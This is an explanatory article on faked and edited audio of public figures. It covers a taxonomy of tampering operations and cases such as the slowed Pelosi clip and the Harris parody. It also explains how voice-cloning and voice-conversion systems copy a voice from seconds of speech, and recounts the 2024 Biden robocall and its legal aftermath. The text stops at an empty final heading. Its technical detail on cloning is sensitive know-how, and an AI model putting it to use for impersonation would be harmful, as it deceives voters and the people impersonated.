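# Faked and altered speech of public figures: voice cloning, edited recordings and how to check them

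## What it means to fake or alter a public figure's speech

Faked speech of public figures is audio, alone or in a video, that makes a politician, celebrity or other well-known person appear to say something they never said, or to say it in a way they never did. Some of it is voice cloning, in which software generates speech that imitates a particular real person. The rest consists of genuine recordings that someone has cut, rearranged or distorted. The word "deepfake" fits only the synthetic kind. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fakes" for cruder work, and traced decades of audio and video manipulation to show that clips can deceive people without advanced software.

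*SpeechVerifier* (2025), a technical paper on verifying recordings, describes four parties to the problem. A speaker, such as a public institution or a celebrity, publishes a statement. Other people download and repost it. An attacker edits the recording or imitates the voice and circulates the result. The public then encounters conflicting versions and needs a practical way to tell which one to trust.

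Much of the technical difficulty in checking recordings comes from people who repost them without meaning any harm. Social media platforms compress what users upload, so a copy shared in good faith is rarely identical to the file the speaker published. A check that rejected every change would reject most of these copies.

### Seven operations

*SpeechVerifier* lists seven things an attacker can do. The table shows each one applied to the sentence "I do not agree" or a close variant.

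| Operation | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Cuts out a stretch of speech and closes the gap | "I do not agree" loses "not" and becomes "I do agree" |
| Splicing | Inserts recorded speech from elsewhere, or joins pieces that were not adjacent | A "not" from another speech turns "I do agree" into "I do not agree" |
| Substitution | Replaces a stretch of speech with other speech | "Disagree" takes the place of "agree", giving "I do not disagree" |
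| Silencing | Mutes a word but keeps the time it occupied | "I do", a short gap, "agree" |
| Reordering | Moves pieces of the recording around | "I do not agree" becomes "Do I not agree?" |
| Text-to-speech (TTS) | Types a sentence for software to speak in the person's voice | Any sentence at all, such as "I agree completely" |
| Voice conversion | Changes a recording of one speaker so that another seems to say the same words | An actor says "I agree", and the result sounds like the senator |

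Deletion, splicing, substitution, silencing and reordering require only a genuine recording and ordinary editing software. Text-to-speech and voice conversion require software that can reproduce a particular voice. An attacker can also combine both approaches, for example by generating the word "not" in a cloned voice and inserting it into a real speech. The result is a partial fake, in which nearly all of the audio is genuine. *A Cross-Verification Approach for Protecting World Leaders from Fake and Tampered Audio* (Shan and Tsai, 2020) uses a shorter list of edits: insertion (splicing in the table), deletion and replacement (substitution).

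### Changed words, changed speaker, and harmless processing

*SpeechVerifier* defines tampering as a malicious modification that changes the meaning of what a person says or who seems to be speaking. The paper's examples of benign operations, which change neither, are compression, re-encoding (saving the file again in another form), resampling (changing how many times per second the file stores the sound level) and noise suppression.

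The paper reports how much each operation changed the words and the voice in real recordings. Speech-recognition software transcribed each result to give a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the words in the original. A second program measured voice similarity by comparing speaker embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise how a voice sounds whatever words it speaks. Deleting about a tenth of the audio produced a word error rate of 21.65% but left the voice 99.04% similar to the original. Voice conversion changed the voice more than the words, with a word error rate of 8.60% and a voice similarity of only 41.60%. MP3 compression had little effect on either, with a word error rate of 1.15% and a voice similarity of 95.60%.

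The amount of change in the sound is a poor guide to whether the change matters. In the same test, noise suppression gave a word error rate of 8.24%, close to that of voice conversion, although the paper attributes most such errors to the recognition software. Resampling lowered voice similarity to 78%, a larger drop than almost any of the edits to the words caused. *SpeechVerifier* gives the example of a 20-second speech in which an attacker turns "do not" into "do". The edit affects about a fifth of a second, and the acoustic similarity to the original stays above 99%.

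The tool used to edit a recording also doesn't determine whether the edit is an attack. In these experiments, noise suppression muted the quiet parts of a recording, and silencing muted a part that contained speech. Both used muting, but only silencing was an attack, because it removed a word.

The paper simulated voice conversion by shifting the pitch of a recording, for example by four semitones, so that the speaker sounded like somebody else. Someone impersonating a senator does the opposite, altering an actor's voice to sound like the senator's. A good impersonation would score high for similarity to the senator, but attributing the words to the senator would still be false. "Changed speaker" therefore has to mean that someone other than the apparent speaker produced the words, however similar the two voices sound.

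### Four hard cases

On 22 May 2019, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave an interview on stage at a conference in Washington. Within hours, a version was circulating in which she seemed to slur her words. Journalists at the *Washington Post* and outside researchers concluded that someone had slowed the video to about 75% of its original speed and had apparently also adjusted the pitch, because slowing a recording deepens the voice. One copy on Facebook drew more than 2.3 million views in two days, and commenters called her drunk (Harwell, 2019, *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral*).

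The clip's running time supports the estimate that it was slowed to 75% of its original speed. *Manipulated Video Targeting Pelosi Goes Viral*, an article by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, put the clip at 3 minutes 7 seconds, more than 40 seconds longer than the same passage on the public-affairs channel C-SPAN. If the clip ran at 75% speed, the original passage would last about 140 seconds, which is 47 seconds shorter. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the video was slowed "by" 75%, which would have made the clip four times as long as the original passage.

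The words in the slowed clip are all Pelosi's, in the order she spoke them. The editor changed her delivery, which listeners use to judge whether a person is sober, tired or ill. None of the seven operations describes this edit, so the definition doesn't cover the clip. Counting delivery as part of the meaning would cover it, but would also cover any lecture played at one and a half times its speed. *Manipulated Nancy Pelosi video may be a sign of things to come* (Ferran, Gallagher and Parkinson, 2019) reported that platforms reacted to the clip in different ways, with YouTube removing copies.

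A day after the interview, President Trump tweeted another video of Pelosi, a montage of about 30 seconds of pauses and stumbles from a 21-minute press briefing. Valverde (2019), in *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech*, compared it with other footage and found that nobody had manipulated her voice. But the montage joins pieces that were not adjacent, which is splicing. Under a literal reading of the list, the montage is therefore tampering, but the slowed clip is not. Valverde gave the slowed clip her site's harshest rating and called the montage merely unflattering editing, and most people would probably agree with her.

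A clip can mislead even when nothing inside it has been edited. On 7 March 2020 Dan Scavino, the White House director of social media, tweeted 13 seconds of Joe Biden speaking at a campaign event. Biden says "We can only re-elect Donald Trump", and the clip ends there. *Video shared by Trump omits full context of Biden’s comments* (Sherman, 2020) gives the rest of the sentence as "if in fact we get engaged in this circular firing squad here". Biden was asking Democrats to stop attacking one another. Twitter labelled the post "manipulated media", the first time it had used the label, and Scavino replied that the video "was NOT manipulated".

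Who was right depends on whether "deletion" includes trimming the ends of a recording. If it does, every quotation in a news bulletin is tampering. If it covers only cuts inside the clip, Scavino's 13 seconds are intact and fall outside the definition. Only the narrower reading is workable, but it leaves out excerpts that mislead without being altered. A politician who says "I do not agree with those who call this law a mistake" supports the law, but an excerpt of her first four words suggests that she opposes something.

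Altered context is thus a separate kind of change from altered words and altered speaker. It depends on where a clip starts and stops and on the caption the person posting it writes. Scavino's caption also named the wrong city. The *Washington Post*'s fact-checkers made a similar distinction in their guide to manipulated video, which has three categories: missing context, deceptive editing and malicious transformation. First Draft discusses the guide with the fact-checking column's editor, Glenn Kessler, in *What's behind the Washington Post's guide to manipulated video*. According to VideoNuze's list of the terms, the guide uses "isolation" for a brief clip that misrepresents a longer event.

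Parody raises the opposite problem, because the definition covers recordings that may deceive nobody. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr. Reagan, posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", in which a clone of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Harris never said this, so the recording is fake even though its title calls it a parody. The word "malicious" in *SpeechVerifier*'s definition might exempt jokes, but the sound of a recording doesn't show whether its maker was malicious.

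A parody label is also separate from the audio, so it can be lost when a recording is shared. Elon Musk reposted the video with only the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, without mentioning parody. His post had more than 123 million views, according to *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024), while Kohls had roughly 80,000 followers on the same platform. Musk clarified that the video was a parody by late Sunday, two days after sharing it, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*.

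California's legislature responded with a law that defined materially deceptive content as material that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", a definition Judge John Mendez quoted in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Under this test, the same sound file can count as deceptive or not, depending on what the surrounding post tells viewers. Mendez blocked the law on free-speech grounds, reasoning that people could answer such videos with more speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) granted the plaintiffs summary judgment. Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, reported that people still disagreed about whether such videos are satire two years after Kohls's post.

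The last hard case is a synthetic voice reading words that the person really wrote. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs made the audiobook of Melania Trump's memoir, which runs 7 hours and 1 minute, from a replica of her voice and under her direction, according to Good Morning America's *Melania Trump releases audiobook of memoir created with artificial intelligence* (2025). The audiobook is text-to-speech, which is on the list of operations, but it falls outside the principle behind the list because the words are hers, she approved the copy of her voice, and there was no earlier recording to alter. Only the reading aloud was invented, and she announced that openly. *An AI-generated version of Trump's voice is used in ad* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that President Trump's administration likewise gave permission for a clone of his voice to narrate an advert for the mortgage company Fannie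 Mae, and that the video carried a disclaimer.

The case looks worse without permission. American campaigns have begun using clones of opponents' voices to read out their printed quotations, a practice that Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the 'Deep-Not-So-Fake'* calls the "deep-not-so-fake". One consultant in the article, Nicolas Magalhaes, objected that although people have always remixed politicians' remarks, the politicians in older clips had at least spoken the words. He has a point, since print carries no tone of voice and whoever makes the clone decides whether "I do not agree" sounds regretful or contemptuous. As with the Pelosi clip, the problem is that the delivery is made up, even though the words are accurate.

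### Why public figures are exposed, and why they are easier to protect

Attackers can easily find recordings of public figures to work from. VoxCeleb, a collection used by speech researchers, contains more than 150,000 utterances by 1,251 celebrities, or about 120 per person, taken from interviews and other public videos. Shan and Tsai noted in 2020 that synthesis systems could already imitate a voice from very little data, and a serving politician leaves hours of clean speech in public archives. Listeners also know the voice already, so a fake doesn't have to say who is speaking, and a statement from a head of government has consequences that the same statement from a private citizen would not.

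The attacker's aim is usually one of these:

- to discredit the person, through a damaging statement or an appearance of being unfit for office;
- to sway a vote or a policy dispute;
- to borrow the person's authority and obtain money, information or obedience from the listener;
- to mock, with deception following if the label drops off.

Once the public knows that voices are easy to clone, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as synthetic. The advantage this gives the politician is called the liar's dividend.

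Fame also makes fakes easier to check, because several news organisations record the same speech by a national leader and a doubtful clip can usually be compared with another recording. The Associated Press exposed the slowed Pelosi video by playing it beside C-SPAN's footage, and Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) pointed to news organisations' own clips, in which she speaks at an average speed. Shan and Tsai base their proposal on the availability of multiple recordings. Comparison with a trusted recording works however convincing the fake is, because nobody has to find a flaw in the fake itself. It can also confirm that a clip is genuine.

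The protection covers only what the person said in public. When a clip matches nothing in the archive, Shan and Tsai conclude only that the speaker did not make the statement to the press as an official announcement. The recording could still be real. A private telephone call or a supposed leak from a closed meeting has no second recording to compare it with.

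## How text-to-speech and voice conversion copy a voice

Text-to-speech and voice conversion both produce new speech in a real person's voice, but text-to-speech starts from written text and voice conversion starts from a recording of another speaker. Similar software can generate the few synthetic words in a partly faked recording.

### From a written sentence to a copied voice

For many years, most speech software joined fragments from a large library of one speaker's recordings, so a new voice required a new library. In September 2016 the AI company DeepMind published WaveNet, a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) that generated the sound wave itself. A digital recording is a list of numbers giving the sound level at successive instants, and WaveNet predicted each number from the ones before it. Its speech sounded more natural than earlier systems' speech, but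 DeepMind said at the time that WaveNet needed too much computing power for everyday use.

Raw audio is difficult to generate directly because it contains more than ten thousand numbers per second, each typically with 65,536 possible values. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft system that instead generates a compressed description of the sound, which a separate program expands into a waveform. Several later systems built on this approach.

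Suppose somebody gives VALL-E the sentence "I do not agree", a three-second recording of a person's speech, and a transcript of that recording. VALL-E then works in four steps.

1. It converts the sentence into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. "I do not agree" has about ten. It does the same with the transcript and puts those phonemes in front.
2. A codec, which is a program that compresses and restores audio, turns the three-second recording into tokens. VALL-E's codec describes each seventy-fifth of a second with eight codes, and picks each code from a list of 1,024. Three seconds become 225 groups of eight codes.
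3. The model predicts the codes that should come next, given all the phonemes and the codes of the reference recording.
4. The codec's decoder turns the predicted codes into a waveform.

The model therefore clones a voice by continuing a recording. It has the text of the whole passage but the sound of only the first three seconds, and it generates the remaining audio. To do this, it estimates p(C | x, P), the probability of a set of codes C given the phonemes x and the reference codes P. The codec represents one second of speech with 600 codes, compared with 24,000 numbers in the raw audio.

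The first of the eight codes in each group gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code corrects part of the remaining error. Broad properties such as the speaker's identity depend mostly on the early codes, and fine detail on the later ones. VALL-E therefore uses two networks. One predicts the first code of every group in order, which also determines how long the spoken sentence lasts. The other predicts the second code of every group in the sentence, then the third, and so on up to the eighth.

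Wang and colleagues trained these networks on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks by about 7,000 speakers. Since a recording of one reader normally continues in the same voice, the networks learned to keep the voice constant. They can then copy a new person's voice without further training, so researchers call the method "zero-shot". *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes the successor system, which uses the same procedure with a voice sample and its transcript.

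The VALL-E paper tests the effects of the text and the reference recording separately. Removing the recording from the network that predicts the first codes cut speaker similarity from 0.585 to 0.236, but the word error rate stayed at 5.9%. In the other network, adding the phonemes cut the word error rate from 19.6% to 3.0% and hardly changed the voice. Adding the recording as well raised similarity from 0.541 to 0.732.

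These similarity scores measure the angle between the speaker embeddings of two recordings. Each embedding is a list of numbers, and the score for embeddings a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Different real recordings of the same speaker don't reach 1 either, and scored 0.754 on average in the VALL-E tests. Scores from different programs or test collections aren't comparable, and they are only a rough guide to what people hear. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) compared eleven speech models with the judgments of 1,290 listeners, and the best model accounted for 61% of the variation that a model could in principle predict.

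An embedding can also supply the voice for synthesis. *YourTTS* (Casanova, Weber and colleagues, 2021) presented a single model that performs both text-to-speech and voice conversion for speakers absent from its training data. It takes the voice from one embedding that summarises the whole reference recording. On the VALL-E team's audiobook test, YourTTS scored 0.337 for speaker similarity and VALL-E scored 0.580. Human raters scored similarity at 3.45 out of 5 for YourTTS, 4.38 for VALL-E and 4.5 for real recordings. VALL-E had far more training data, so the gap doesn't prove that a full recording is always a better guide than an embedding.

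### A system from 2026

In *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) described a family of models that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba has released for anyone to download. The basic design resembles VALL-E's, in which a model predicts codes and a decoder turns them into sound.

| | VALL-E (2023) | Qwen3-TTS (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training speech | 60,000 hours, in English | More than 5 million hours, in ten languages |
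| Shortest advertised reference | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| What supplies the voice | A recording with its transcript | A speaker embedding, or a recording with its transcript |
| Codes for one second of speech | 600 | 200 in the faster version |
| Delay before the first sound | Not reported | 97 milliseconds in the fastest model |

Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice in real time from an embedding. Using a recording with its transcript instead better preserves prosody (the rhythm, stress, and rise and fall of speech). The best version of the model had a word error rate of 1.24% on a standard English test.

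Hu and colleagues also compared their models with two commercial services, MiniMax and ElevenLabs. The larger of their two fast models had higher speaker similarity than either service in all ten languages. But the ElevenLabs model they tested, Multilingual v2, is now old. In *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the newer ElevenLabs v4 against their own downloadable model, Drama 3. ElevenLabs v4 made fewer errors in 14 of 24 languages, Drama 3 in nine, and they tied in Portuguese. On the same Chinese test set, Multilingual v2 had an error rate of about 16% and v4 had 0.66%, although the two reports scored the speech separately.

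High-quality cloning no longer requires a data centre. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released a cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026).

### From 20 minutes of speech to three seconds

In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a prototype that let a user type new words into a recording of someone's voice. Adobe never released it. The table shows how much speech VoCo and later systems needed from the target.

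| Date | System | Speech needed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Adobe VoCo | About 20 minutes | Adobe's demonstration |
| 2018 | An adaptation of WaveNet | A few minutes | DeepMind's researchers |
| 2020 | 15.ai, a free website for fictional characters' voices | 15 seconds | The site's creator |
| 2021 | YourTTS, with extra training on the voice | Less than 1 minute | Casanova and colleagues |
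| 2023 | VALL-E | 3 seconds | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | 3 seconds | Hu and colleagues |

The decline was less steady than these dates suggest. Wang and colleagues cite research from 2018 that already produced good speech from three seconds of audio, but only for speakers similar to those in the training data. The figures also measure different things. YourTTS could copy a voice without extra training, and less than a minute of audio was needed only to adjust the model for voices or recording conditions unlike those in its training data.

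As voice cloning came to need less speech from the target, it needed far more from other people. Google's Tacotron 2, a system from the same period as the WaveNet adaptation, produced unintelligible speech when it was trained on only 24 minutes of recordings in total. It had to learn both how to speak and whose voice to use from those recordings. A model trained on millions of hours of speech can already produce many different voices, so the reference recording only has to indicate which one to use.

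Three seconds is also a minimum, and longer references usually give a closer copy. On a collection of speakers with varied accents, VALL-E's similarity score rose from 0.382 with three seconds to 0.484 with ten. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish system, reports 0.56 with five seconds and 0.64 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. The system failed with longer references, and at 60 seconds its character error rate (like word error rate, but counted by letter) reached 47%. The drop in the audio needed, from minutes to seconds, changes little for a senator with hours of speeches online, but it matters more for people who have only a short clip in public.

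### Voice conversion: one person's performance in another's voice

A recorded sentence contains words, prosody (the pattern of pitch and timing), and timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch. *ProsoCodec* (2026) defines voice conversion as changing the timbre while strictly preserving the words and the prosody. If an actor says "I do not agree" slowly and with a sigh, a version converted to a senator's voice should keep the slow pace and the sigh.

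Separating these ingredients is hard because they all shape the same sound wave. One method compresses the actor's speech into a description that keeps the words but little of the voice. A decoder then rebuilds the sound with the target's timbre. According to *SynthVC* (2025), some of the actor's timbre leaks into the result if the description keeps too much detail, and the words become harder to understand if it keeps too little. Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Universal Speech Content Factorization* that simpler mathematics can also work. They separated words from timbre with a linear transformation, which multiplies and adds the measurements of the sound, and needed only a few seconds of the target's speech.

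In *MSR-Codec* (2025), swapping only the speaker embedding changed the timbre but left the average pitch close to the original speaker's. An actor with a much higher voice than the senator's would therefore sound like the senator speaking at an unusually high pitch. The system can also take its prosody from a recording of the target, which moves the pitch towards the target's but loses the actor's own delivery.

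Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *X-VC*, addressed leakage by training their model on pairs of recordings with the same words in two voices, one real and one converted. Two people rarely record the same sentence with identical timing, so the team used an existing conversion program to create about 20,000 hours of converted speech from 10,000 hours of real speech. The model represents the target voice with a speaker embedding and a detailed record of how the reference sound changes from moment to moment. Without the embedding, speaker similarity in a Chinese test fell from 0.72 to 0.61.

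X-VC can convert speech while the performer is still talking. It needs 240 milliseconds of sound before it can produce output: 120 for the segment it is converting, 20 to smooth the join with the next segment, and 100 for context from the sound that follows. Computation adds 58 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card, so the total delay is about 0.3 seconds. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a system that doesn't wait for following sound.

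Fifteen listeners rated the similarity of X-VC's output to the target voice at 3.98 out of 5 in English and 3.89 in Chinese. The word error rate for live English conversion was 3.14%, compared with 1.96% for the original recordings. In tests on complete recordings, the similarity score was 0.63 in English and 0.73 in Chinese, but 0.52 or lower when the performer and the target spoke different languages.

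The main advantage of TTS for an impersonator is that it requires only a script, not acting. The same script can also produce different readings. When VALL-E generated "I must do something about it" twice, one version stressed "must" and the other didn't. Voice conversion requires a performer but keeps that person's hesitations, anger or laughter, which are hard to specify in writing. It also lets an impersonator answer questions during a call. TTS can start speaking almost as quickly, but a person or another program has to write each reply first.

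Voice conversion can give an actor's speech a senator's timbre, but it also keeps the actor's mistakes in imitating how the senator talks. Accent lies largely in pronunciation and prosody, so a system that preserves the actor's pronunciation and prosody will tend to preserve the actor's accent too.

### Replacing a few words in a real recording

VoCo edited speech by combining speech synthesis, recorded sounds, voice conversion and waveform joining, according to *dots.tts.edit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Most later systems instead use a neural network to fill a gap in the recording, based on the new text and the real speech on either side.

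Suppose an editor wants to turn "I do agree" into "I do not agree". Software first matches the transcript to the recording to find when each word starts and ends. It then compares the old and new transcripts and marks where they differ. A model generates "not", using the surrounding speech as a guide to the voice, pace and background. *EditVoice* (2026) describes a system that does this without changing any speech tokens outside the marked region. The new stretch can be longer or shorter than the old one.

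Researchers can make training examples for speech editing from ordinary recordings. *CosyEdit* (2026) cut words out of real sentences and trained a model to restore them, which teaches it to insert words. Training it to turn the complete sentence into the shortened one teaches it to delete them.

Even deleting a word can add synthetic speech to a recording. Speakers blend each word into the next, so a plain cut between words may leave an audible join. *TalkLess* (2025) describes a tool that shortens recordings and re-synthesises half of the word on each side of a cut to avoid this. Drama 3 regenerates a whole neighbouring word. If it removed "not" from "I do not agree", it would also replace the speaker's "do" with a synthetic one.

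Whether the unedited words keep their original sound depends on how the system assembles the clip. In one set of tests, Han and colleagues pasted the new audio into the original recording and blended the edges, so everything outside the edit was original sound. In another, they decoded the entire clip from codec tokens, so even the unchanged words were reconstructed. The dots.tts.edit system generates the complete sentence anew, using the original as a guide. The pasted version is a partial fake because it mixes original and generated audio. In the fully regenerated version, the person really said most of the words, but none of the sound comes directly from the original recording.

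For small changes, dots.tts.edit had an error rate of 1.74% in the edited words and 0.78% in the rest. On a harder set, with longer replacements and several changes at once, the error rate in the edited words rose to 14.45%.

The system can also change delivery without changing any words. A user can select a phrase and alter its pitch or speed, or lengthen a pause. In tests, the resulting pitch was within about 1.5 semitones of the requested pitch on average. This kind of software can make one phrase sound hesitant and leave the rest at normal speed, whereas the editor of the slowed Pelosi video altered the speed of a whole clip.

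### What cloning systems still do badly

Emotion remains difficult to produce on request. Wang, Li and colleagues used their system to try to give neutral recordings a particular emotion. An AI judge detected the intended emotion in 38% of the results, compared with 20% of the recordings before editing. When the originals were already strongly emotional, the system succeeded only 8.5% of the time. Drama 3 scored higher on a different test, with 55.5% accuracy at first and 58.2% after three rounds of revision, but a competing system reached 69.3%.

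Emotion is hard to copy partly because it changes the voice itself. Han and colleagues compared real recordings of four people reading the same sentences in different styles. Whispering lowered a person's similarity score against their own normal voice by 0.31. Training a model to maximise similarity scores therefore discourages whispering, so the team trained Drama 3 on human preferences instead. Systems can copy an emotion more easily when the reference recording contains it, as VALL-E did with angry speech.

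Accents are harder to assess because many tests measure only whether speech-recognition software can transcribe the words. VALL-E's listening tests provide some direct evidence. On audiobooks, listeners rated the clones nearly as similar to the target as real recordings were. On the collection with varied accents, the clones scored 3.81 for similarity and the real recordings 4.29. Recent systems handle many more languages, but not equally well. In the Drama 3 report, all six systems tested in Cantonese had error rates above 17%, compared with about 2% or less in English, though the recognition software may have caused some of those errors.

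Text-to-speech systems have become better at long passages. Qwen3-TTS can generate more than ten minutes of continuous speech, and on texts of 200 to 2,000 words its best version had a word error rate of 1.2% in English and 1.5% in Chinese. But Hu and colleagues ran that test with a voice that had received extra training, so it doesn't show that a voice cloned from three seconds of audio would do as well. Many systems divide long texts into chunks, which can cause problems where the chunks meet. When the Alania-2 team used the end of each chunk as a guide for the next, the voice gradually drifted, so they went back to using the original reference throughout.

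Background noise or echo in the reference recording can affect the cloned speech. In the *Alania-2* tests, noise 12 decibels quieter than the speech in the reference made the model skip between 29% and 49% of the words it was supposed to say. VALL-E copied the echo in a reference along with the voice, so a fake private telephone call made from a speech in a large hall could sound as if the person were still in the hall.

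## The Biden robocall of January 2024

On Sunday 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's Democratic presidential primary two days later. Biden had no part in the call. Investigators later obtained emails, text messages and payment records covering nearly every step of the scheme. Many of them appear in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and broadcasting regulator, which fined the man responsible.

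### From script to phone call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, wrote the script himself. It complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats to take part in the Republican primary, and added "What a bunch of malarkey." It then said "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," which was misleading because voting in a primary doesn't use up anyone's vote in the general election. The script never gave Biden's name. Kramer told investigators he included "malarkey" because it is Biden's signature catchphrase and gets people's attention.

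At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed the script to Paul Carpenter, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. Carpenter made the recording with text-to-speech software on ElevenLabs' website and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 on Kramer's behalf.

On Friday, Kramer had asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. He supplied a list of likely Democratic voters and told the company to leave the message on answering machines as well.

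He also chose the number that voters would see on their screens, a practice called spoofing. The number belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group asking people to write Biden's name on the ballot. Biden had not entered the primary because New Hampshire was holding it in defiance of the national party's calendar. Voice Broadcasting added a last sentence, not in the cloned voice, telling people to call the same number to stop further calls. The treasurer's phone began ringing at about 6:17 that evening. After ten more calls, the treasurer left dinner at a restaurant to start correcting the message, and reported it to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

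Company records show 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. Kramer remembered sending the message to 5,000 people. The company's figure is better evidence, but it counts calls the system started, some of which may have reached nobody.

The call's effect on turnout is unknown. The FCC did not try to measure it, because the law it applied required only an intention to deceive or harm. Kramer denied that the call had kept voters away and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, according to Fortune (2024). But Biden could have won easily even if several hundred of his supporters had stayed at home. Any effect was probably limited, since the message reached at most 9,581 phones and some people who heard it will have voted anyway.

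### Kramer's motive

Kramer said he wanted to warn the country about AI. He testified at his trial that people using AI in campaigns kept calling him, that the lack of regulation worried him, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. He recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Some of the evidence fits this. He told investigators that he picked the treasurer partly for that person's media contacts, and that he knew the treasurer "would blow it up". So he seems to have expected the call to be exposed.

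Kramer does not seem to have expected to be exposed. On Monday morning he texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh". According to Carpenter, Kramer also said that nobody could trace a spoofed call, and asked him to delete their emails. Kramer admitted his role on 26 February, five weeks after the call and three days after Carpenter told the story to NBC News. A warning about AI needed somebody to explain it, but Kramer stayed silent until he had little choice. He had also done paid work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents in the primary, though he said Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the call.

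### Tracing the call and tracing the voice

Kramer was wrong about spoofing. It changes the number on the recipient's screen, but each phone company still knows which company handed it the call, so investigators can trace the call back. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that does this for the FCC, found that Lingo Telecom had put some of the calls onto the network. Lingo named Life Corporation as the source. Life named Voice Broadcasting, with which it shared owners, and identified Kramer as the client. Life's answers to the FCC's subpoena are dated 7 February, so investigators had Kramer's name 16 days before Carpenter spoke to the press.

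Pindrop, a voice-security company, concluded from the audio alone that ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software had generated the recording. This kind of analysis compares a clip with the output of known speech systems and looks for small regularities that each system leaves in the sound. Carpenter later confirmed that he had used ElevenLabs.

Audio analysis could identify the software but not the customer, since every ElevenLabs user has access to the same system. Investigators would have needed the company's account records to identify the customer. The phone records led to Kramer, and would have done so even if he had hired a human mimic, but they did not show how the voice was made.

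Tracing a recording through phone companies does not work for a clip that first appears on an anonymous social media account. Audio analysis can recognise only systems whose output the analyst has already studied, and anyone can now download a cloning model and modify it.

### Fines, an acquittal and a lawsuit

The call led to four sets of proceedings.

| Proceeding | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|
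| FCC case over caller ID authentication | Lingo Telecom | Settlement for $1 million, August 2024 |
| FCC case over spoofing | Kramer | Fine of $6 million, September 2024 |
| New Hampshire criminal trial | Kramer | Acquittal on all charges, June 2025 |
| Civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | Kramer and three companies | Companies settled; judgment against Kramer for $22,500, November 2025 |

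The FCC had first sought $2 million from Lingo (WBUR, 2024). Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, check more carefully who its customers were, and follow strict rules for verifying the phone numbers they displayed.

To calculate Kramer's fine, the FCC started from $1,000 per call, its usual figure for mass spoofing, and doubled it because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious. It then multiplied the $2,000 by 3,000, the number of calls its staff had individually verified. Applying the same rate to all 9,581 calls would have given about $19.2 million.

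Kramer was fined for displaying a false phone number. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids displaying misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, and a violation doesn't depend on what the caller says. The cloned voice served as evidence of intent. The law would not have applied if Kramer had displayed his own number, no matter how closely the voice resembled Biden's.

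New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony that carries up to seven years in prison, and with impersonating a candidate. He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. A Belknap County jury acquitted him of all charges (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

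### Why the jury and the regulator reached different results

Jurors don't give reasons, so any explanation of the acquittal is partly guesswork. But the two cases differed in ways that favoured the regulator.

Kramer admitted making the call, but prosecutors had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that he had committed election crimes, and the straw poll argument gave jurors a reason to doubt that. New Hampshire had broken the national party's rules by voting when it did, and Biden had not campaigned there or put his name on the ballot, although the party eventually seated the state's delegates. Biden's absence may also have weakened the impersonation charge. The script's wording may have helped Kramer too, because it told people to "save" their vote without explicitly saying that they could vote only once.

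The FCC's case did not depend on whether the primary counted. It found that Kramer meant to harm the treasurer by sending many confused callers to that person's phone, and his own statements proved that he had chosen the number deliberately. The FCC also treats intent to defraud as sufficient whether or not anyone acted on the lie, so it did not need to find a voter who had stayed home.

Kramer fought the charges at his trial, where he testified, but he never answered the FCC's notice proposing the fine. The commissioners decided that matter on documents alone, and one of them, Nathan Simington, dissented.

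The League of Women Voters, which campaigns for voting rights, filed a civil suit in March 2024 with its New Hampshire branch and three voters. Kramer did not respond, so the court entered a default judgment. According to the League, the court found for the plaintiffs on all four claims under the Voting Rights Act, the main federal robocall law and two state laws on political messages. It awarded each of the three voters $7,500 and permanently barred Kramer from running similar campaigns anywhere in the country. The League called the ruling a critical precedent, but a default judgment offers little guidance for later cases in which the defendant contests the claims.

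### The unpaid money

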